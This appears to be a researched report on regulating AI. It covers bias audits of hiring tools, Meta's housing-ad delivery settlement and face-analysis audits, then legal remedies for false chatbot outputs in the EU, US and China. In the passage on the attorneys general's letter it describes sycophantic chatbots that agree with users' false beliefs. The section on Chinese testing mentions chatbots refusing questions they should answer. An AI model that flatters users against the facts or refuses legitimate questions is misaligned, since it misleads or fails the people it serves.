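Suppose an authority starts to supervise a hiring tool that selects 30% of men and 20% of women. A year later the tool selects 30% of men and 26% of women, so the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four. Supervision may not have caused all of that six-point fall. If the gap in similar unsupervised tools fell from ten points to six over the same year, perhaps because developers everywhere had found better training data, supervision probably accounts for only two of the six points.

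The bias may also have moved elsewhere. An employer could switch to a tool the authority doesn't cover, or managers could start rejecting the extra women at interview. A gap can also narrow without helping anyone. If the tool now selected only 22% of men and still 20% of women, the gap would be two points, but women's chances would be the same as before.

A convincing evaluation therefore measures the gap before and after supervision begins, compares it with the gap in unsupervised systems, and checks what happened elsewhere. None of the cases below meets all three conditions, but some come much closer than others.

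### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers may use an automated tool for hiring decisions only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The auditor, who must be independent, calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. But under the city's rules, the auditor decides how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

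The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 for women has complied and can keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue. The law's direct aim is disclosure, so any reduction in bias would have to come from what employers, developers or applicants do with the results. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation.

Few employers published anything at first. In September 2023, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported finding results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). A later search found 116 audits published by early November 2024, still few for a city with so many employers.

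### Why the missing audits are hard to interpret

These counts can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to each CV can decide, without telling anyone, that the score is just one factor among several. The ICO often doubted similar judgements that British employers made about their hiring tools.

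An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also links the law's limited effect to employers' discretion.

The same discretion makes the published results unreliable as a guide to hiring tools in general. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer that receives a bad result has good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law does not apply, and either way the public may never see the figure. Dropping a biased tool would be a benefit of the law, but a count of published audits would miss that too.

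Even a published impact ratio may misrepresent an employer's own hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that the city's guidance lets a developer give an auditor data from several employers, and appears to combine all of it in one calculation. Suppose a bank and a supermarket use the same tool. At the bank it selects 40 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women, and at the supermarket 80 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women. In the combined data, the tool selects 120 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women, an impact ratio of exactly 1. The bank could publish that ratio even though women who apply there are half as likely as men to be selected.

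Auditors have also had trouble with the law's requirements. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the required metrics and the reliability of the data among the problems they had when writing software to automate these audits. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells auditing services, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but they also know the procedure first-hand.

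### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

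The clearest evidence comes from RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), which reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one at the same companies. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. An applicant who doesn't know that software screened the application has no reason to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will miss the employers that disclose the least.

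The 17 instances are only potential violations, and one company could account for several. Results from 32 companies are also weak evidence of the citywide rate. The audit is good evidence that the department missed problems, but it does not measure the amount of bias in hiring.

The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That could bring in more audits from employers that clearly fall under the law. It would do less about employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, unless the city narrows their discretion or makes them record their reasons, as the EU's AI Act does for developers that claim an exemption. Another of the Comptroller's audits, which City & State (2026) covered in August, found that the city also relies on self-reporting by its own agencies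 to learn which AI tools they use.

Local Law 144 therefore fails the standard at the first step. Nobody measured the gaps in New York's hiring tools before July 2023, so the published ratios have no baseline. A researcher with a developer's records could still estimate the law's effect by comparing how one tool treated applicants for jobs in New York and in neighbouring New Jersey, before and after the law took effect.

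### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that the algorithms that choose who sees a housing ad relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed but trivial for a company of its size. The requirement that Meta change how it delivers housing ads mattered more than the penalty.

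In an earlier settlement, reached in 2019 with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Facebook agreed to limit advertisers' options for targeting housing ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, cite an outside audit that found Meta's audience-building tools could still produce demographically skewed audiences despite those limits.

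A landlord can choose a balanced audience for an ad and still reach a skewed one, because ads compete in an auction for each chance to appear to a user. An ad's value in the auction is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and the software estimates a 3% chance that a particular man will click and a 2% chance that a particular woman will. The ad is worth 0.4 for the man and 0.3 for the woman. If a rival ad is worth 0.35 for each of them, only the man sees the housing ad.

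Meta's Variance Reduction System regularly compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it, and raises or lowers later bids to make the two groups more alike. If it multiplied the bid for the woman by 1.5, the ad would be worth 0.4 for her as well and would win. The system uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest figures on the ad's audience to predict which adjustment will narrow the gap. It does not receive any individual's sex or race.

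### The targets and the results

Meta measures the gap, which it calls "variance", in impressions (single displays of an ad to a user). The variance is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for an ad's actual audience to match its eligible audience. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

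The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10%, and lower targets for the share within 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results every four months. The table gives figures for ads with at least 300 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its later reports of March 2024 and June 2024.

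| Share of ads within the limit | First target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% limit | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Estimated race, 10% limit | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Estimated race, 5% limit | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% |

Meta met every target. Its results improved while the targets were rising, then almost levelled off, most clearly for race at the 10% limit. Meta may have aimed for the targets and gone little further, or the remaining gaps may have been harder to close.

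The first period in the table began in January 2023, when the system was already running, so the table has no figures from before it started. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fills part of that gap by reporting a test by Meta's own researchers. They ran the system for two weeks on randomly allocated segments of ads and compared the results with a control group. The better of two versions cut the share of ads beyond the 10% limit by 76% for gender and 54% for race.

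In early 2024, 18.6% of housing ads still exceeded the limit for race. If the live system worked as well as the test version, about 40% would have exceeded it without the system (0.186/0.46). This estimate is rough because Meta published the relative reductions but not the underlying rates. But a randomized comparison is strong evidence that the system, not a wider trend, narrowed the gap.

### What the outside reviewer could check

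Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse received totals for each ad and recalculated the variance and the share of ads within each limit. Its results matched Meta's exactly, but as Imana and colleagues point out, this mostly confirms that Meta applied the formula correctly. Guidehouse could not see the underlying records for individual users and ran no test ads, so it had limited means to verify the totals.

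Guidehouse tested parts of the process with invented data on a million users, and the work uncovered mistakes. In late 2023 a software fault left some of the samples that Meta used to estimate the eligible audience too small. Guidehouse calculated that the fault could have inflated the results by at most 0.13 percentage points, while Meta's narrowest margin above a target was 1.2 points. In early 2024 Guidehouse found that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because advertisers had labelled them as both housing and another category. Adding them back did not change the outcome.

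Meta adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. In one of Guidehouse's tests with invented data, 54.2% of ads were within the 5% limit without the noise but only 32.9% with it. The noise therefore probably made Meta's reported results look worse. A reviewer who sees only the noisy totals also can't tell exactly how skewed any single ad was.

### Weaknesses in the targets

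The targets count impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of a housing ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split by sex, the ad's variance by sex is zero, even though it reached 100 men and only one woman. The researchers recommend measuring how many different people in each group an ad reaches.

Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally, however many impressions it has. Meta had to bring 81% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions within the 10% limit for race, which left 19% that could exceed it. Using public data on nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. A company could therefore meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers showed that the settlement allowed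 this, not that Meta did it. They suggest separate targets for small and large advertisers.

The measure also takes the advertiser's audience as given, so an ad aimed at a mostly White town can have almost no variance by race even if hardly any Black users see it.

### Fewer people for the same money

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, using an ordinary advertiser's account. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, insurance and university courses, each for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches on the Variance Reduction System, and left the other unlabelled. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records and balanced them by race and sex.

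In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Sex needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already below 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system. Those ads would inevitably fall fairly close to their own average, so this method somewhat overstates the improvement. But the unlabelled ads reached a clearly different audience, and Meta's controlled test also suggests that the system reduced the variance.

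Ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. The researchers compared the groups in detail for one ad, which was for a hair product. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. The gap had narrowed partly because the group that used to see more of the ad now saw less of it, without the other group seeing more.

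Imana and colleagues also found a way to avoid this loss. Splitting an ad's budget between the groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement limited the gap but set no minimum for the number of people reached, so Meta didn't have to look for such a method. None of these studies measured whether the change helped anyone find a home.

### Where the targets did not apply

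Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair product ad, which tends to reach mostly Black women, by labelling copies of it as housing, employment or credit ads. Black users made up 43–44% of the audience for the housing copies, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. They made up 55–60% for the employment and credit copies, not far from the 60–65% for the unlabelled ad. The variance for job and credit ads stayed above the 10% limit.

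Because the company, the ad and the basic technology were the same, this comparison is the closest the literature comes to testing the effect of binding targets alone. It suggests that Meta made larger corrections where it had promised a court it would meet a numerical target. The test used a single ad on three audiences, so the size of the difference may not hold for real job or loan ads.

### After the settlement

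The court order bound Meta only during the settlement's term, which ran until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department's text of the agreement. Meta could still face a new lawsuit under the Fair Housing Act, but it no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer.

The public record had already become sparser by then. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, when it listed five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. Reports were due every four months, so about five more should have followed before the term ended.

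It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded on 1 August 2026 that a Meta help page still had advice on rejected housing ads. Such a page tells advertisers how to submit their ads, so it doesn't show whether Meta still adjusts the bids afterwards. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired ads, as the budgets for all 36 pairs totalled only $1,440.

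### Public audits of face-analysis software

An audit can also have an effect without legal force. In 2018 *Gender Shades* tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The test used photographs of parliamentarians from African and European countries, and the researchers published each company's results. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%.

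Raji and Buolamwini (2019) later repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. According to a summary of the paper, all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall errors fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5% respectively.

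Unlike New York's law, this study has both a baseline measurement and a comparison group. However, the researchers tested the comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, only once, after the first audit. They may have started out worse than the named companies, or they may have been improving just as quickly. Without an earlier test, nobody can compare their progress with that of the named companies.

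The speed and size of the improvement still make it likely that publicity played a part, especially as the group singled out by the first audit gained the most. But the companies knew what that audit had criticised and could have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test. The results cannot rule this out, because both audits used the same photographs. They also tested how well software guesses gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a database of suspects, as Rite Aid's software did.

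These findings are mainly of historical interest because the products date from before 2020, but they remain one of the few direct measurements of what happened to a biased product after outsiders exposed it.

### When an agency changes its own system

Public agencies have also changed or stopped using systems under scrutiny, but the scrutiny was not always the cause. The Dutch benefits office dropped nationality from its risk model eighteen months after the data protection authority's first tip, but it did so to keep the model accurate.

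There is stronger evidence that the authority ended the office's searches by nationality. These stopped two months after investigators arrived on site, although the scandal was also attracting political attention. Neither change was accompanied by figures on how often the office checked foreign and Dutch families before and after.

Withdrawing a system ends any bias the software had, but people still have to make the decisions it automated. If a shop stops using face recognition, its guards may still follow Black customers more often than White ones. An evaluation would have to compare whom the guards stopped with and without the software, but few organisations keep the necessary records after removing it.

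### How the cases compare

| | New York's hiring law | Meta's settlement | Face-analysis audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | None | Share of ads within a set variance | None, but published error rates |
| Measured before | No | Only through a control group | Yes |
| Comparison | None | The same or similar ads without the system | Two companies, tested once |
| What outsiders could examine | Figures that employers chose to publish | Totals from Meta, and test ads | The products' answers |
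| Repeated checks | Yearly, if the employer accepts that the law applies | Every four months during the term | One repeat |
| Consequence of failure | Small fines | Court enforcement | Bad publicity |

Meta's case supports the strongest claim that outside supervision reduced bias. Meta built the system because the settlement required one, a controlled test found that the system reduced variance, and independent researchers observed a similar effect in live ads. However, the claim covers only who sees an ad, and the same evidence shows a drawback for advertisers and users that the official reviewer lacked the data to detect.

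The face-analysis audit suggests only that publicity probably sped up improvements. The audit was possible because anyone could send photographs to the products it tested and count the mistakes, so the companies couldn't keep the results to themselves or decide that the audit did not apply to them. An employer's hiring tool usually requires a login, and an outsider who submits fictitious applications may get only a rejection email, without learning whether the software or a recruiter rejected the candidate.

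The evidence from New York's law does not show whether it reduced bias. The law had more formal authority than two researchers using a set of photographs, but it left the measurement to organisations that could opt out. It may still have had an effect, because some employers may have dropped or repaired a tool after a private audit without outsiders knowing.

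## How can an authority act against false outputs?

An authority can act against false outputs under data protection law, consumer protection law and, in the EU, the rules for very large online platforms. People harmed by a false output can also sue for defamation. Under these laws, an authority or a court can order a company to correct a statement about a person, drop an accuracy claim it can't support, or reduce a risk to the public. None of these laws requires a developer to guarantee that every answer is true. Few cases have reached a final decision. The best-known penalty, Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, did not cover false outputs, and a court has annulled it.

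### Why nobody can check every answer

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Checking them all would take 8.3 million hours, or more than a million people working eight-hour days.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said in a July 2026 proposal that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking over 90% of the time.

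An authority can estimate how often a chatbot is wrong by checking a random sample of its answers. If the true rate is 5%, carefully checking 1,000 answers would measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points. But sampling does not correct the wrong answers that users have already received. The law therefore focuses on how the developer designs and tests the product, what it tells customers about accuracy, and what it does when someone reports a mistake.

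### Data protection and the Holmen complaint

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This covers false statements about identifiable people, but not errors such as a wrong closing time for a polling station.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The output falsely described him as having murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a template answer. In March 2025, noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict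 the use of his data in the meantime, and to fine the company.

OpenAI warns users that its outputs may be inaccurate, which noyb treats as an admission that it cannot comply with the GDPR. That goes further than the text of the law, which requires reasonable steps rather than perfect accuracy. OpenAI replied that noyb's complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since made the chatbot more accurate. According to noyb's account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, the false story stopped appearing after that change. An authority would have to decide whether an improvement made for all users counts as a correction for one of them.

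Correcting a model is harder than correcting a database because the model has no entry for Holmen that someone could change. It generates the sentence from patterns spread across its weights. The developer can train it further on correct examples, but the error may come back when someone words the question differently. The developer can also block all answers about the name, but that would suppress true information too, including about other people with the same name.

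The complaint also raised the question of which authority is responsible. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. noyb argued that this rule should not apply, because OpenAI took its decisions in San Francisco and its Dublin office did mostly sales work. The case still went to Ireland. According to noyb's case page, the Irish authority has led the case since June 2025, and the complaint was still pending 20 months after filing.

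### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data in March 2023, after a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover.

The Garante had also looked at accuracy. It wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly that a fluent answer might still be wrong. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that the Garante regarded the accuracy breach as ongoing in February 2024, when OpenAI gained a recognised establishment in Ireland, so it sent that part of the file to the Irish authority. The fine covered breaches that the Garante considered finished, such as failing to report the data leak, identify a legal basis for training and check users' ages.

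The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case once OpenAI had its Irish establishment, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. It also rejected the distinction between finished and continuing breaches, reasoning that a judge would otherwise have to examine the breaches in detail just to find out which authority was competent.

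*Establish, Then Escape?*, a scholarly critique of the ruling, argues that this leaves a gap. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so it is doubtful that Ireland can punish what the company did then. A dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could escape every pending fine by opening an office in one EU country shortly before the other countries' authorities decide. The court's rule has the advantage that a company faces one decision instead of a dozen conflicting ones, but only if the lead authority can act on conduct from before the company had an EU establishment.

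With accuracy left to the Irish authority, Europe's most prominent case against a chatbot never tested how much accuracy the GDPR requires.

### Deceptive claims about accuracy

US consumer protection law applies to false statements about any subject, but it mainly concerns what a company tells its customers. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

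Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, which it compared to a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model only to classify academic writing. Under an order that became final in August 2025, Workado may not claim that the tool works unless it has reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. Each violation of the order can cost Workado up to $53,088.

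The testers knew who had written each text, so they could count the tool's mistakes without the FTC having to decide which texts were true. But the order lets Workado keep selling the tool without improving it, as long as the company doesn't overstate its accuracy, and accurate advertising doesn't help a student whom a teacher wrongly accuses of using AI.

The case against Rytr went further because it concerned what a product could produce. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's AI writing service gave customers the means to deceive people by generating detailed product reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr accepted a ban on offering any review-writing service, which the FTC cancelled in December 2025. The complaint had alleged that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* points out that it had not alleged that Rytr knew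 of deceptive uses, or even that anyone had published a review written with the tool.

That was a real gap in the evidence. But if an authority has to find published fake reviews first, it also has to trace them to the tool, and an ordinary review doesn't show which software wrote it. The reversal narrows the FTC's approach to acting mainly when a developer misdescribes its product or knows that customers are using it to deceive.

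The July 2026 proposal treats chatbots similarly. *Consumer Finance Monitor* reports that the FTC does not consider "hallucinations", the common name for a model's unintended false outputs, deceptive in themselves, but that misrepresenting how likely they are could be deceptive. The rule therefore poses little risk to a developer that says nothing specific about its error rate, but more to one that publishes an optimistic figure. This could discourage developers from publishing figures at all.

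State attorneys general have claimed broader powers. On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a false belief. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists the letter's legal grounds, which include duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. The attorneys general also call such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users.

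A claim based on a defective product does not depend on advertising, so a state could bring one against a developer that promised nothing. But the state would probably have to show more than a mistake by the chatbot. It would have to show that the design was at fault, for example because the developer had rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with users during training. A letter imposes no duties, and these theories will remain largely untested until a state argues one in court.

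### Defamation lawsuits

Defamation is a private claim brought by the injured person, who must show that a false statement of fact about them reached somebody else. In the United States, they must usually also prove that the publisher was at least careless.

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon found that the answer was wrong and published none of it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial.

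The court gave several independent reasons for ruling against Walters. Given the warnings on the screen and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, as American public figures must. He had also lost nothing and had never asked for a correction. *Walters v. OpenAI* therefore doesn't establish that developers are immune. Someone dismissed because their employer believed a false answer would have a much stronger case.

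Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost business. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after Google searches returned a claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued the company. Wolf River blamed Google's AI systems and sued Google in March 2025. Google then had the case moved to a federal court, as Landymore reported, and no court appears to have decided whether Google is liable. One open question is whether Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, also covers text written by a website's own AI.

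A German court has given less weight to warnings and disclaimers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction and treated Google as directly responsible for the claims, according to UTS (2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, the judges answered that an overview was "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

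The two courts considered different products. Riehl had seen warnings and could compare the output with the original lawsuit, whereas someone searching for a company sees a finished summary at the top of the page. Holmen would struggle with either kind of claim, because nobody else is known to have received the false story before he made it public. The GDPR's accuracy duty covers his case better because it applies even if nobody else received the false output.

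### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with risks to the public rather than wrongs to individuals. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

Such a company must assess each year how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors, and take reasonable measures against the risks. For example, a company that finds its search engine's AI summaries giving wrong voting dates might switch off the summaries for election questions and show the electoral commission's page instead. An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks compliance every year. Researchers approved by a national authority can demand internal data to study these risks. The Commission can fine a company up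 to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A company breaks the DSA by failing to look for a serious risk or to do enough about it, so a platform can give false answers and still comply. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and did not concern false outputs.

AI answers inside a designated service clearly fall under these duties. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google Search, Bing and several social networks how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including hallucinations. A chatbot on its own website fits less easily, because the law was written for services that spread users' content or search the web, and a private conversation with a chatbot does neither. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well over the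 designation threshold, and the Commission examined whether to designate it. If a designation covers only the search function, the DSA could apply to a false sentence when ChatGPT looks something up but not when it gives the same sentence from its training.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers of generative systems to mark their outputs so that software can recognise them as artificial. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties began in August 2026, but developers had a few more months to start marking outputs from systems already on the market.

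Developers can attach the mark to the file as hidden data, which is easy to remove, or work it into the content. One method for text divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, using the preceding words as a key, and makes the model favour one half. A detector that has the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is almost six standard deviations higher, so the text almost certainly came from the marked model.

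Counting the favoured words in a watermarked text does not show whether the text is true. If a watermarked article gives a polling station's closing time as 9 p.m. instead of 8 p.m., the number of favoured words hardly changes. Short answers are also difficult to identify. Ten words of unmarked text would contain five favoured words on average, so finding seven could easily be chance. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark, and a campaigner who wants to deceive can use a model that doesn't add one.

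Readers may nevertheless judge the quality of content by whether it has a mark. They could distrust an accurate AI summary of a new law because it is marked, and trust an unmarked rumour that a person made up. Marks are more useful for tracing where content came from. An authority that finds thousands of fake reviews with one company's mark would have some of the evidence that was missing in the Rytr case.

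### China's accuracy duties and political control

China regulates the content of AI answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to take effective steps to make outputs more accurate and reliable. The same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that undermines state power or national unity. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version requires only improvement, which is more realistic for a technology that makes mistakes.

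Developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. A technical document issued in 2024 sets out how to test them. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject.

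This testing method is more concrete than anything in the AI Act. But its list of risks starts with political content, and one of its definitions of inaccuracy covers answers that seriously conflict with scientific common sense or mainstream opinion. A chatbot could fail for correctly describing an event the government denies, even though it would pass if it repeated the official version.

Chinese courts seem to hold developers to a stricter duty for illegal content than for false outputs. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a user who had received wrong information about a university. It held that developers have a strict duty to keep out illegal content, but need only take reasonable measures against ordinary mistakes. Chinese developers therefore have less reason to prevent false outputs than illegal content.

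A second set of Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, requires visible labels and hidden data on AI-generated content. Platforms must check for the hidden data even if the person who posted the content doesn't say it is AI-generated, which makes these rules stricter than the EU's approach.

### The free-speech objection

An authority that punishes false statements has to decide which statements are false, and a government could use that power against its critics. The dispute over the FTC's July 2026 proposal illustrates this objection. Under the proposal, which followed an executive order by President Trump, a developer that steers a model towards "ideological objectives" without telling users may be acting deceptively. The FTC (2026) says Colorado's AI law appears to coerce developers into altering outputs in this way. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version of the proposal.

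Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) want the FTC to withdraw its proposal. They argue that choosing training data and deciding which answers to reward are editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects as it protects a newspaper's. They compare the proposal to an agency making newspapers either change their reporting or print a prominent disclaimer whenever it thought ideology had displaced accuracy. They also object that the proposal takes sides, because its examples of distortion are "equity" and attempts to correct "historical injustices". A later administration could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

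They add that the idea of an accurate model is confused. A single statement can be true or false, but a developer has to train any usable model to prefer some answers over others, so there is no neutral version to return to. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* the proposal applies similar reasoning to flattery, and calls OpenAI's decision to make a model less sycophantic an editorial choice. If courts agreed, the First Amendment could also be an obstacle for the attorneys general who want companies to curb such outputs.

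FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) notes that consumers turn to AI for financial, legal and medical help, which makes its integrity a consumer protection issue and gives authorities a reason to intervene. Arguments about editorial freedom do little to help someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine. The comparison with newspapers is also imperfect, because a newspaper's readers all see the same article and can challenge it in public, while a chatbot's mistake may reach only the person least able to notice it.

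The objection is strongest where people disagree about values or about how to interpret the facts. It is much weaker for facts such as a closing time, a drug dose or a criminal record. The three groups accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries. The objection has less legal force in the EU, where the law allows proportionate limits on expression to protect other rights, but the political danger is the same there.

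### Can an authority regulate accuracy without deciding what is true?

One reply to the objection is that an authority can require developers to test their products, publish error rates and correct proven mistakes without judging individual opinions. The three groups support part of this. They suggest standard summaries of a model's properties ("model cards") and disclosure of the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. They think benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are not yet reliable enough for a legal duty but could serve as evidence for claims that companies already make.

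Measuring an error rate requires a set of correct answers. For Workado's detector, these came from a record of who had written each text. For a general chatbot, somebody has to choose both the questions and the correct answers. China's security assessment also uses tests and pass rates, and it enforces political control because the state decides what counts as acceptable. A rule about process protects free speech only if the authority can't decide the correct answers as it likes. The authority could restrict the test to facts that can be looked up, let independent experts choose the questions, and publish them afterwards so that others can challenge the answers.

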